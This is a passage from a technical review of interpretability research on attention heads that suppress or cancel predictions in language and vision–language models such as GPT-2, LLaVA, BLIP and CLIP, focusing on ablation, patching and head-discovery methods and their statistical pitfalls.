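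Wang then kept this head's attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among the source positions, so that each weight applied to a different value. On the hierarchical task, the head's average contribution to $R$ shrank by 82 per cent, from −0.216 to −0.040. On the modular task, it shrank by 52 per cent, from −0.215 to −0.103, though the confidence interval for this change only just excludes zero. In each of the other four settings, shuffling removed 77 to 83 per cent of the strongest canceller's contribution.

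So an attention map can stay unchanged while most of the suppression disappears. The shuffle alone doesn't show which content matters, because it also moves the values of punctuation and the start-of-text token. For L11.H4, the evidence about which content matters comes from the split by source. Replacing the values with those from the same positions in another prompt would test the content more directly.

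A head's role also depends on the task. Wang removed the 410M model's two canceller groups while the model answered questions about antonyms and capital cities. On capitals, removal raised the correct answer's logit by 0.14 and 0.23, so both groups were still suppressing it. On antonyms, removing the cancellers found with the modular rules made little difference (+0.03), but removing those found with the hierarchical rules lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so those heads had been raising it.

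All three heads in the modular group also belong to the hierarchical group of six, so the large effect on antonyms must involve the other three (L10.H8, L13.H1 and L19.H15), alone or together with the shared heads. L11.H4 supports antonyms only slightly, since removing it alone lowered the correct logit by 0.069. These figures don't include the logits of wrong answers, which may also have changed. Still, a name such as "canceller" describes what a head does on one task, and the same caution applies to "object suppression" in BLIP.

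### When other heads make up for the loss

Self-repair after an ablation can happen in at least two ways. A backup head may start to do what the ablated head did, or a head that was suppressing the ablated head's prediction may suppress it less, as L10H7 and L11H10 do when the name movers are ablated.

McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of self-repair to copy suppression in one narrow task, the sentences about John and Mary. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of "John", but removing it lowers that logit by only 1.0, because other components restore 2.0. If copy suppression accounts for 39 per cent of the repair, 0.78 comes from suppressing heads that now lower the logit less, and the other 1.22 comes from elsewhere. The percentage is a share of the repair, not of the head's original effect. It also comes from a task that strongly engages the negative heads, and may be quite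 different in ordinary text.

In this example, ablation alone would underestimate the head's direct contribution by two-thirds. It can also underestimate a suppressing head's contribution. L11H10 takes over some of the suppression when L10H7 is removed, so removing L10H7 alone understates its effect. If the repair exceeded the original loss, removing a head that promotes a word would raise the word's score, making the head look like a suppressor.

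Wang's groups allow a rough check on whether cancellers react to writers in this way. If cancellers only counteracted what the writers add, removing both groups would have the same effect as removing the writers alone, because there would be nothing left to counteract. With zero ablation, the joint effect is instead close to the sum of the separate effects, with a gap of at most 0.09 nats, so the cancellers seem to work against the correct label whether or not the writers are present.

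The results from mean ablation are less clear. In the 1B model with hierarchical rules, removing the writers lowered $R$ by 0.44, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.28. Removing both lowered $R$ by 0.34. The drop would have been 0.17 if the two effects were independent, and 0.44 if the cancellers depended entirely on the writers. Some of the cancellers' effect in this setting may therefore be a response to the writers.

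### Removing one head or hundreds from LLaVA

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* that single-head ablation works poorly in these models. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph, using 200 photographs that each model had identified correctly. Because the zeros used in ordinary knockout can fall outside the normal range, they replaced the image's keys and values in a head with averages from 100 photographs. This removed what was specific to the picture but left the head's access to the text intact.

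In 80 per cent of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5 per cent of the difference in the answer's logit. Kim and colleagues suggest that many heads contribute to the answer and that others can compensate when one is removed. A suppressing head could be equally hard to find. If ten heads lower the score of "dog" and the other nine compensate when one is removed, removing any one of them may have little effect on the score.

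They therefore removed image information from 75 per cent of the heads at once, which is 768 of LLaVA's 1,024. They did this 10,000 times for each photograph, with a different random selection each time, and fitted a linear model:

$$\hat{\pi} = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The predicted logit of the object's name is $\hat{\pi}$, on a scale where 0 is the logit with all heads ablated and 1 is the full model's logit. The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates the contribution of head $h$. A head that uses the image to lower the score of the object's name should have a negative coefficient.

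The linear model explained more than 77 per cent of the variance on average in every model tested. Choosing heads by its coefficients preserved most of the answer with fewer heads than choosing them by single-head ablation or by attention to the image. Kim and colleagues had to remove considerably more heads to destroy the answer than they had to keep to preserve it, which is good evidence of redundancy. The gap grew with model size.

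A head's coefficient did not correlate significantly with how much the head attends to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attend heavily to the image but contribute little to the answer. This is another reason not to infer a LLaVA head's effect from its attention map.

The method can miss suppressors. With three-quarters of the heads cut off from the image, the model predicts the object only weakly. A head that suppresses strong predictions, as copy suppressors do, would then have little to suppress, and its coefficient could be close to zero even if the head matters in the intact model. Group ablation reduces compensation by other heads, but it measures each head's effect in a badly damaged network.

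Kim and colleagues also used ablation to find which text positions receive image information. They kept only the heads needed for most of the answer and let image information reach only the final colon and parts of the word "ASSISTANT". This preserved 97.7 per cent of the remaining logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which helps explain why Golovanevsky and colleagues found small effects at the answer word in the question and larger ones at the marker before the reply.

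### Heads with negative mediation scores

Two studies patched heads between pictures with and without an object and found some with a negative effect, as one would expect of a head that suppresses the object. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, took photographs and had an image-editing model paint over the object in a second copy. They copied one head's output from the original into the run on the edited picture and measured how much of the model's lost performance returned. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, who are not the team behind LLaVA, adapted the method to questions about where one object is relative to another. Their score, the mediation fraction, is

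$$\text{MF} = \frac{L_{\text{edited}}-L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{edited}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. Suppose the loss is 0.5 on the original picture and 2.0 on the edited one. If patching a head brings the loss down to 1.7, the score is +0.2, and if it raises the loss to 2.3, the score is −0.2.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues found many heads with negative scores, especially in the model InternVL-3.5. They suggest that these heads carry evidence against the correct output or contextual information that conflicts with it. They removed the heads with the highest scores and those with scores near zero, but not those with negative scores.

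In two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and in Qwen2.5-VL, Liu and colleagues set growing numbers of the heads with the most negative scores to zero. Accuracy fell gradually, by amounts that varied between models, with no consistent gains. It should have risen if these heads normally work against the right answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that a head can score negative because its pasted output doesn't fit the edited picture, even if the head is harmless or useful in a normal run.

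This conclusion is fair for the heads as a group, but it doesn't rule out individual suppressors. Liu and colleagues ranked the negative heads by their scores on two tasks together, naming an object's coordinates and judging its relation to another object, but Wang's results on antonyms show that a head can help on one task and hinder on another. Zeroing many heads also disturbs the model in other ways, which could hide a small gain. LLaVA-1.5-7B is also not a very informative test case for spatial relations, since it scored 24.8 per cent on the study's four-way questions, where guessing would give 25.

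### Gains from deleting heads in CLIP

Removing some attention heads from CLIP improves its performance. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors and compares their directions, so a search for a caption returns the pictures whose vectors match it best. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in CLIP's image encoder that make these searches worse.

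They first tested all 144 heads of a Chinese version of CLIP by removing them one at a time. The score was the average share of searches that found the right picture among the top 1, 5 and 10 results. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised the score from 79.9 to 81.1. Removing all the heads whose individual removal had helped brought it to 82.5. On separate test pictures, the joint removal produced a smaller gain, from 81.1 to 82.6, as one would expect because they had chosen the heads by their results on the first set.

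Lin and colleagues then used automatic searches to choose larger groups to remove, typically 30 to 40 per cent of the heads. For an English-language CLIP, removing them raised the score on one standard collection from 58.9 to 61.5, and every size of model improved. These heads clearly did some harm on those tasks, and they could have done so in at least three ways.

- A head may write against the right match, lowering the similarity between a picture and its own caption. This is suppression in the usual sense.
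- It may raise the similarity of a wrong picture. Removing it helps the right picture in the ranking without changing the right picture's own score.
- It may add noise, raising the right picture's score in some searches and lowering it in others.

The last possibility can improve accuracy even when the head has no average effect on the right answer. Suppose that without the head, the right answer leads its rival by 1 on every input. The head adds 2 to this lead on half the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half, so the lead becomes +3 or −1 and the model is right half the time. Removing the head raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, while the average lead stays at 1.

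Lin and colleagues suspect that some heads respond to misleading cues or to biases and noise in CLIP's training data. Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues had already improved CLIP on one classification task by removing heads associated with misleading cues. Neither set of results shows that the removed heads lowered the score of the correct match.

The effect of removing heads also depended on the type of image. Removing the groups chosen on ordinary photographs raised the share of searches that ranked the right picture first from 74.8 to about 77.5 per cent on other natural images, but lowered it from 17.1 to about 14.5 per cent on images such as code and formulas. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to how these images differ from those used to choose the heads, and partly to CLIP's poor reasoning.

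Their "ablation" doesn't fully remove a head, which makes the gains harder to interpret. It multiplies the head's attention to every image patch by 0.1 and then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. If the head had 0.1 of its attention on the class token (the extra vector that represents the whole image), that share rises to about 0.53, and this increase could explain part of the improvement. In one test, multiplying by 0.1 also worked better than multiplying by smaller numbers. Smaller numbers should have worked better if the only problem were the information the heads took from the patches.

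## How the method of finding heads shapes the result

Lin and colleagues could remove all 144 heads of CLIP's image encoder one at a time, but larger models have a thousand heads or more. Researchers usually rank the heads with a quick score and run slower experiments only on the highest-ranked ones. In models that take images, the score is often how much attention a head gives to the relevant part of the image. A head that attends away from that part ranks low, regardless of its output.

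### Ranking heads by where they look

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, write the common form of such a discovery score as

$$M_h = \text{average over examples } x \text{ of } \frac{1}{|Q_x|}\sum_{i\in Q_x}\sum_{j\in T_x} a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

Here $T_x$ is the set of image tokens that cover the target region, and $Q_x$ is the set of text positions from which the researcher reads the attention. If the question has two words, and head $h$ places 0.30 of its attention on the target from one word and 0.10 from the other, its score for that example is the mean, 0.20. The heads with the highest average scores across examples form the discovered set.

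Two groups had recently published versions of this score. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked about each panel in turn. They scored the model's 1,152 heads by the attention from the last token of the prompt and selected the top 100. When they forced these heads to attend to one panel, the answer described that panel 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance.

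In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around an object described in words. They compared several versions of the score and found that the choice of text positions mattered most. Using the tokens of the generated answer gave the best results. Masking the top 20 heads lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points.

Both groups reported that random heads had little effect. Kadir and Sonntag point out that each had tried only one random set.

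### Twelve versions of one score

Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices in the score and tried every combination on Qwen3-VL-8B:

- The question either gives a position, such as "What is happening in the third panel from the left?", or refers to an object, such as "Find the truck."
- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question (the query span) or from the generated answer.
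- The pictures are comic panels or photographs from COCO, a collection with labelled objects.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 sets of 100 heads. The table shows how many heads two sets share when they differ in one choice.

| What changes | Heads shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Picture collection | median 84 (range 78–91) |
| Type of question | median 55 (35–79) |
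| Text positions | median 49 (36–79) |

Two unrelated lists of 100 heads would share about nine. The lists from all versions of the score overlap more than this, so the versions pick up something in common. But about half of a typical list depends on where the researcher reads the attention. This position also affects how much the type of question matters. The lists for the two types of question share 73 to 79 heads when attention is read from the words of the question, but only 35 to 37 when it is read from the last token. This adds to the doubt about comparing BLIP with LLaVA, because their attention maps come from different positions.

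A published list can also miss most or all of the heads in a group that matters. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) sorts heads by the step they perform and compares them with the ranking by Gandikota and Bau. The top 100 heads in that ranking include 23 of the 32 that read the panel about to be described, 3 of the 18 from a step that the paper calls binding and its associated queries and keys, and none of the 16 involved in choosing the language of the answer.

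### Steering heads and hiding the picture from them

To find out whether the model uses what these heads read, Kadir and Sonntag ran two tests on every set.

In the steering test, they force the heads in a set $S$ to look at one region $r$ of the picture. They change each head's query-key scores before the softmax:

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \begin{cases} s_{ij}+\beta & \text{if } j \text{ is in } r\\ s_{ij}-\beta & \text{if } j \text{ is elsewhere in the image}\\ s_{ij} & \text{if } j \text{ is text}\end{cases}$$

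The model sees four photographs in a two-by-two grid and a multiple-choice question whose options correspond to the photographs. Let $c$ be the correct option, $d$ a random wrong one, and $P(c\mid S\to r)$ the probability of $c$ when the heads look at region $r$. The steering score is

$$\text{average of } P(c\mid S\to r_c) - P(c\mid S\to r_d)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_d$ are the photographs for $c$ and $d$. A score of zero means that it makes no difference on average which of the two the heads look at.

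In the masking test, they use attention knockout to hide the picture from the heads in $S$, subtracting $\beta$ from the scores of all image tokens. The model answers a four-way question about what a photograph shows. Kadir and Sonntag compare a matched photograph, which shows the correct answer, with a mismatched one, which shows none of the options:

$$\text{masking score} = (P_{\text{matched}}-P^{\text{masked}}_{\text{matched}}) - (P_{\text{mismatched}}-P^{\text{masked}}_{\text{mismatched}})$$

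Masking one set of heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.995 to 0.883 on matched photographs and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on mismatched ones. The score is the fall on matched photographs minus the fall on mismatched ones, which gives 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125. The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of general damage to the model, but the change on mismatched photographs was close to zero for every set, so in practice the score measures the fall on matched photographs.

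### Why the random sets matter

Changes to some layers may disrupt a model more than changes to others, whichever heads one picks. For each discovered set, Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 20 layer-matched random sets, with the same number of heads from each layer and none of the discovered heads. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the discovered set, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

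With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is too high to remain significant after correcting for 12 tests, so 250 random sets were drawn for the two most promising cases.

| Question | Attention read from | Masking score (comics, COCO) | Steering score (comics, COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.009, −0.002 | −0.003, 0.159 |
| Position | Answer | 0.017, 0.038 | 0.033, 0.073 |
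| Position | Words of the question | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.139, 0.169 |
| Object | Last token | 0.002, −0.002 | −0.303, −0.132 |
| Object | Answer | 0.030, 0.010 | 0.078, 0.102 |
| Object | Words of the question | 0.116, 0.126 | 0.173, 0.148 |

No discovered set clearly outperformed the random sets, although several had steering scores that look respectable on their own. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Even for the discovered set that ranked highest against the random sets, with a score of 0.173, two random sets scored as high or higher (p = 0.14). With so wide a range, a researcher who used only one random set could have reached very different conclusions depending on which set was drawn.

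The masking results are much clearer, because random sets scored close to zero. The two sets of heads found from questions about objects, with attention read from the words of the question, scored higher than all 250 of their random sets and were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Only these two sets remained significant after correction for 12 tests (adjusted p = 0.048). Random sets matched on attention to the image as well as on layer didn't reproduce the effect.

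General damage doesn't explain it either. Kadir and Sonntag masked the image from whole layers, from 400 random heads, and from the 100 heads with the most attention on the first token, a typical attention sink. None of these interventions scored above 0.025. Masking the image from the 100 heads that attend most to it scored −0.002.

Kadir and Sonntag call heads that pass this test "necessary", which is still a rather strong word because the model gave the correct letter a probability of about 0.88 even with the picture hidden from the best 100 heads.

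The effect arises while the model reads the question. Masking the second COCO set only at the question and answer options produced an effect of 0.140, and masking it only at the last token had no effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, Kim and colleagues found that image information mattered at the end of the prompt. The difference may come from the model or the task, since a multiple-choice question lets the model compare each option with the picture as it reads.

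A second masking test used grids of four photographs and hid only one at a time from the heads:

$$P(c\mid \text{hide } r_d) - P(c\mid \text{hide } r_c)$$

Both terms hide an area of the same size, so general damage cancels within each item. Removing the correct photograph from the picture itself gave a maximum of 0.716. The sets found from question words or answers scored 0.18 to 0.38, and the last-token sets scored at most 0.007. Two last-token sets scored only 0.004 and 0.001 but still beat all 100 of their random sets, because the random scores hardly varied, so a set can rank well even when its effect is negligible.

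In these tests, attention from the question tokens worked better, whereas Park and colleagues got their best results from the answer tokens. Both findings may be right for their own tasks. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but the coordinates of a box take several tokens, and the model may attend to the image as it writes each one.

### Weak steering and other models

The steering result needs an important qualification, because the intervention also stops a head from attending to text. Kadir and Sonntag used $\beta = 10{,}000$, the default in Gandikota and Bau's code, and at that strength the softmax puts practically all of a head's attention on the chosen region. With $\beta = 3$ the change is much milder. A head with 0.95 of its attention on text and 0.0125 on each of four photographs would end up with about 0.21 on the chosen photograph and 0.79 on text.

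In a pilot at $\beta = 3$, the two best sets from the masking test had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while the highest scores among the five random sets for each were 0.029 and 0.347, respectively. These gaps are large, although five random sets can't give a p-value below 1/6. Strong steering may make almost any head carry information about the chosen photograph, or it may damage the answer unpredictably. I therefore read the main result as a finding about strong steering, not as evidence that the discovered heads have no special influence.

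The masking effect for object questions and question words also appeared in two other models, but the scores were smaller, at 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B. Both scores were higher than those of all 20 random sets. Neither model showed the weaker effect for questions about position. Kadir and Sonntag then found new heads in each of five models and tested the models on eight other collections of questions.

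| Model | Sets from question words or answers | Their random sets | Last-token set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.140–0.211 | 0.006–0.032 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.217–0.231 | 0.025–0.043 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.366–0.402 | 0.070–0.097 | 0.022 |
| Ovis1.5-Llama3-8B | 0.204–0.254 | 0.005–0.023 | 0.024 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.071–0.133 | 0.004–0.033 | 0.024 |

The discovered sets beat their random sets in every model, but their advantage over the last token disappears in Qwen3.5-9B. This comparison also uses only one random set per discovered set, which matters less here than in the steering test because random masking scores vary little. Some questions are also flawed. On MathVista, a collection of mathematical diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right option 73 per cent of the time when the picture didn't show the answer.

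Kadir and Sonntag ran the full 12-way comparison on only one model. They list mean ablation, resample ablation and activation patching as future tests.

### Heads that read written words in CLIP

Random heads can also have large effects in CLIP. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the heads through which a word written on an object misleads CLIP. The "suppression" in the title refers to the researchers suppressing these heads.

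One method trains a network to split the output of each late-layer head into separate features, then scores the heads in two ways. The clarity score measures how similar the pictures that most activate a feature are to one another. It tends to be lower for a writing feature than for a cat feature, because pictures with writing may have nothing else in common, so a low score suggests that a head responds to text. The other score uses gradients to estimate how much of a feature's activation comes from patches with writing on them.

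For each selected head they replaced the attention weights of the class token with

$$a'_0=\alpha, \qquad a'_i = a_i\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_{j\geq 1}a_j}\quad\text{for each patch } i$$

where position 0 is the class token itself. They set $\alpha$ to 1, so the class token no longer read anything from the patches through these heads. As a control, they did the same to 20 random sets of equal size from the same late layers. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for heads selected by the clarity score. All but the last column refer to pictures with misleading writing.

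| CLIP version | Selected heads | Random sets, mean ± standard deviation | Best random set | Ordinary pictures: selected, random mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 ± 12.4 | +11.8 | −0.4, −11.6 |
| L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 ± 12.7 | +11.7 | −0.3, −8.2 |
| H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 ± 7.0 | +16.5 | −0.5, −4.3 |
| g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 ± 9.5 | +16.4 | −0.8, −3.9 |
| bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 ± 17.0 | +12.6 | −3.3, −8.9 |

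The selected heads beat the best of 20 random sets in all five versions, which is good evidence that the selection works. But on bigG/14 the margin is only 0.2 points, and the selected set is less than one standard deviation above the random average. Heads chosen by the gradient score did better than the selected set on that model, with a gain of 18.0 points. A single random set on bigG/14 could have produced anything from a gain of 12.6 points to a loss of 45.6.

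The choice of pictures can affect this score much more than it did for Kadir and Sonntag. Liu and colleagues compared the clarity ranking of heads in B/16 with the effect of disabling each head on its own. The rank correlation was 0.611 when they scored the heads on clean pictures, but 0.166 when every picture had one of five words on it. CLIP treats pictures with the same word on them as similar, so features for writing no longer had low clarity scores. On H/14, the correlation fell from 0.280 to zero.

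They also switched off text-reading heads in the image encoder of Gemma 3, a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy rose by only about one point. Switching off one random set of heads worked about as well on the easy and medium questions, with differences of at most 5 answers in 3,166. On the hard questions, switching off the text-reading heads gave 28 more correct answers than switching off the random set. Without this comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from switching off text-reading heads.

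### Heads linked to invented objects in LLaVA

Captions from LLaVA sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for the heads responsible. They generated captions for 200 photographs with LLaVA-1.5-7B and ranked the heads by how much less each one attended to the image when the caption named an invented object than when it named a real one.

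They then removed heads one at a time, including some outside this shortlist, and measured how the log-probability of the invented words changed. They kept the 32 heads with the largest effects, so the final set needn't contain the heads with the largest drops in attention. They don't say whether removing these heads made the invented words more likely, which would mean the heads had been suppressing the words, or less likely, which would mean the heads had been promoting them.

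Sandhu and colleagues used the 32 heads in two ways. They trained a small add-on that changes only these heads, using human captions as good examples and LLaVA's faulty ones as bad examples. They also lowered the logits of object words whenever the heads attended too little to the image. If $g$ is the share of the heads' attention on the image, the added amount is

$$10\times\min(0,\; g-0.08)$$

The largest possible penalty is therefore 0.8, which divides a word's odds by about 2.2. This penalty suppresses object words, but it comes from an external rule.

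On 400 new photographs, the two changes together reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 37 to 23 per cent. The captions also shrank from an average of 61.1 words to 29.6, which left fewer opportunities for error, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 78 to 70 per cent.

To check whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained the same add-on on one random set of heads matched by layer. On 200 photographs, 40 per cent of captions then contained an invented object, about the same as without an add-on. With the selected heads, the rate was 10 per cent. The difference is large, but it comes from one random set, and they do not report caption lengths for this comparison. The 10 per cent rate is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the add-on alone reduced the rate only to 26.5 per cent.

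Sandhu and colleagues tested the effect of length by limiting the original and modified models to the same number of tokens. With a limit of 64 tokens, the two changes reduced the share of faulty captions from 28.0 to 21.5 per cent, and with a limit of 128, from 51.2 to 21.5 per cent. But the modified model wrote much shorter captions at both limits. It is fairer to compare its captions at the higher limit (43.7 words) with the original model's at the lower limit (49.5 words). The reduction is then from 28.0 to 21.5 per cent, or 23 per cent instead of the 58 per cent found when both models had the 128-token limit. Length therefore explains much of the larger reduction, though probably not all of it. Sandhu and colleagues say the most important missing control is a comparison at fully matched length.

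### Why reversing the ranking doesn't find suppressors

If a discovery score ranks the heads that attend to an object highest, most of the lowest-ranked heads are probably there because they attend little to the image at all, rather than because they avoid the object. The random sets of heads that Kadir and Sonntag drew gave the whole image about 0.04 to 0.06 of their attention on average, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for the discovered sets. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) similarly reports that text tokens receive more attention on average than image tokens in all 60 heads it compares.

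If a head puts 0.05 of its attention on a grid of four photographs and has no preference among them, each photograph gets about 0.0125. Avoiding one photograph completely would lower the head's score for it by only 0.0125, to zero. A head that never looks at the image would also score zero. Gandikota and Bau chose raw attention because it excludes heads that ignore the image. That makes sense for finding heads that look at a photograph, but it doesn't help find heads that avoid one.

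The gradient score for CLIP has the same limitation. For patch $i$, the gradient is

$$a_i\left(g_i-\sum_j a_j g_j\right)$$

where $g_i$ measures how strongly the patch's value vector activates the feature. If the attention weight $a_i$ is close to zero, so is the gradient. The score also discards negative gradients, which belong to patches that would weaken the feature if they received more attention.

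An attention score ranks heads that attend to an object and write against it high, together with heads that support the object. Telling them apart requires the sign of their effect, but the tests by Kadir and Sonntag detect only unusually high scores. Masking the heads that write against the object should raise the probability of the right answer and give a negative masking score.

Their table does contain two negative steering scores that resemble suppression. When they forced the last-token heads for object questions to attend to the correct photograph, the model became less likely to choose it. The comics set scored −0.303, below all 20 random sets, whose average was +0.303. The COCO set scored −0.132, but four random sets scored lower. Masking either set had almost no effect, so the heads together don't seem to suppress the right answer in normal use. Strong steering probably causes the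 negative scores by pushing the heads into a state they never reach without it. Individual heads with opposite effects could still cancel each other out within a set of 100, as with Wang's writers and cancellers.

### A better baseline for low attention

In BLIP, the strong attention that L5.H3 gives to outlier patches is enough to leave less for the puppy. To find out whether a head avoids the puppy in particular, one can ask how it divides the attention that remains for ordinary patches. If $T$ is the set of ordinary patches that show the puppy and $N$ is the set of all ordinary patches, the puppy's share is

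$$\frac{\sum_{j\in T}a_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in N}a_{ij}} = \frac{\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j\in N}e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The scores of outliers and text tokens cancel out of this ratio. Suppose the puppy covers 20 per cent of the ordinary patches, and two heads each give it 0.02 of their attention. The first head puts 0.90 on outliers, so the puppy gets 0.02 of the remaining 0.10, or 20 per cent, which matches its share of the patches. The second puts 0.10 on outliers, so the puppy gets 0.02 of the remaining 0.90, or about 2 per cent. Only the second head avoids the puppy, although a map of attention to the puppy's patches would look the same for both.

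A low share of attention on the puppy could still be due to its position or colour. Asking about something else in the same picture controls for this. If the head avoids whatever the question names, the puppy's share should rise when the question is about the grass.

For a claim about outliers in LLaVA, the comparison heads should come from the same layer and give the image a similar total amount of attention, so that a head doesn't qualify just by attending mostly to text. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which studies how models compare two pictures, shows that matching on attention can change a result. In one of four comparisons, heads matched on attention between the pictures closed about 40 per cent of the gap between random heads and the selected ones. In the other three, they did about as well as random heads.

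A single head can be compared with only a few others in its layer. BLIP has 12 cross-attention heads per layer, so even the most extreme one can't have a rank p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. LLaVA has 32 per layer, so the minimum is 0.031 before correcting for the number of heads tested. Comparisons within a layer therefore can't establish that a BLIP head is unusual. Stronger evidence would have to come from how the same head responds to many pictures and questions.

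## Do the roles carry over to other models?

Golovanevsky and colleagues studied one model with cross-attention and one without, and drew conclusions about both designs. McDougall and colleagues worked out most of what one head does in GPT-2 Small, which is very small by current standards. Both findings would be more useful if they carried over to other models. That could mean that another model has a head with the same number, a head that attends to the same positions, a head with the same effect on the answer, or a group of heads that solve a task in the same steps.

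### Index, attention, effect and algorithm

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 3 and 7 along with all their weights wouldn't change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect heads that do the same job in two separately trained models to have the same number. The order of the layers does matter, because each layer's output feeds into later ones, so researchers can reasonably compare how deep in a network a type of head appears. The full index (layer and head number) is comparable only between models with shared training, such as two checkpoints (saved copies) from one training run, or a model and a version fine-tuned from it.

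| What may carry over | Evidence that it does | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Index | The same head in a related model passes the same tests | Whether anything holds for models trained separately |
| Attention pattern | Similar attention weights on matched inputs, from equivalent positions, against the same baseline | Whether the head promotes or suppresses what it attends to |
| Causal effect | The same intervention moves the answer in the same direction, by a similar share | How the head produces the effect |
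| Algorithm | Interventions on the links between components show the same steps | Which heads carry out each step |

Heads with the same index can have different roles in different models, as L10H7 does. In GPT-2 Small, it lowers the score of the correct name in the sentences about John and Mary. Stanford researchers later trained other models of the same design, and in one of them, removing L10H7 weakens the preference for the correct name more than removing any other head. In Pythia 160M, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads, L10H7 is one of the five heads that most strongly favour the wrong name early in training. The results for the Stanford model and Pythia come from *Copying Before Suppression*, by Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin.

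### What BLIP and LLaVA can't show about cross-attention

In BLIP, Golovanevsky and colleagues found one head that attends to the object named by the answer word and one that attends away from it. In LLaVA, they found only heads that attend away from outliers. They attribute this difference to cross-attention, but the models and tests also differ in other ways.

| | BLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| How the text reads the image | Cross-attention | Self-attention over image and text together |
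| Heads tested | 144 | 1,024 |
| Language component | Text encoder of a question-answering model | Vicuna, a chat model descended from Llama 2 |
| Prompt | Question only | Question and an instruction to answer in one word |
| Accuracy on the three tasks | 16.1–66.1% | 40.9–79.3% |
| Position used for patching and attention maps | Correct answer word in the question | Marker that opens the reply |

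Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the models in some measure, such as how strongly their best head attends to the named object. If the separate influences simply add up, then

$$\Delta = \beta_{\text{fusion}}+\beta_{\text{size}}+\beta_{\text{training}}+\beta_{\text{prompt}}+\beta_{\text{position}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_{\text{fusion}}$ is the effect of cross-attention, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between two models of the same design. Comparing two models gives a single value of $\Delta$, and many combinations of the terms on the right-hand side fit it, including some in which $\beta_{\text{fusion}}$ is zero.

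The patching position may well account for much of the contrast. When Golovanevsky and colleagues patched LLaVA at the answer word, as they had done in BLIP, the effects were tiny and no head met their criterion for a universal head, which left no LLaVA heads to assign roles to. Moving to the marker was a sensible way to find heads that affect LLaVA's answer. But the marker doesn't name an object, so a head wouldn't necessarily attend from there to the puppy in particular.

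The answer word is also a worse place to look in LLaVA because its text positions can't attend to later ones. In items where the correct option comes before "or", the other option comes after the answer word, so the model can't be choosing between the two at that word.

In an appendix, Golovanevsky and colleagues write that LLaVA's heads connect neither the answer word nor the marker to the relevant image patches, but they describe attention maps only from the marker. But when they changed the text, patching LLaVA's entire self-attention block at the answer word had a marked effect in layers 0 and 21, which they compare to the effect of BLIP's cross-attention in layer 3. This doesn't show that LLaVA connects the word to the picture, because the word itself changes in this experiment, and patching may only restore the information that it was "puppy".

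They also support the contrast by citing earlier work on small models by Nikolai Ilinykh and Simon Dobnik. They say it found that cross-attention connects noun phrases to objects, while attention between words captures grammatical relations. Attention between words can't connect a noun to an image region in any model, so this isn't evidence about LLaVA, where words can attend to the image directly. They also mention a more relevant comparison by Stella Frank and colleagues, who removed parts of the input from several models. VisualBERT, which uses self-attention, was less sensitive to missing images than ViLBERT, which uses cross-attention. However, this result is about whole models and doesn't show what individual heads do.

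Researchers could remove the position term without training any models by mapping attention from both the answer word and the end of the prompt in both models. To isolate the effect of cross-attention, they would need two kinds of model that differ only in how the image reaches the text, with several of each trained from different random starts. With three of each kind, all three cross-attention models would rank above the other three by chance 1 time in 20.

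### Pythia prefers the wrong name before the right one

Dahiya and Blondin's comparison is better because they took the same measurements in three sizes of Pythia and at many points in training. They used sentences like the one about John and Mary, and mainly measured the logit difference $D$ between the correct answer, "John", and the repeated name, "Mary".

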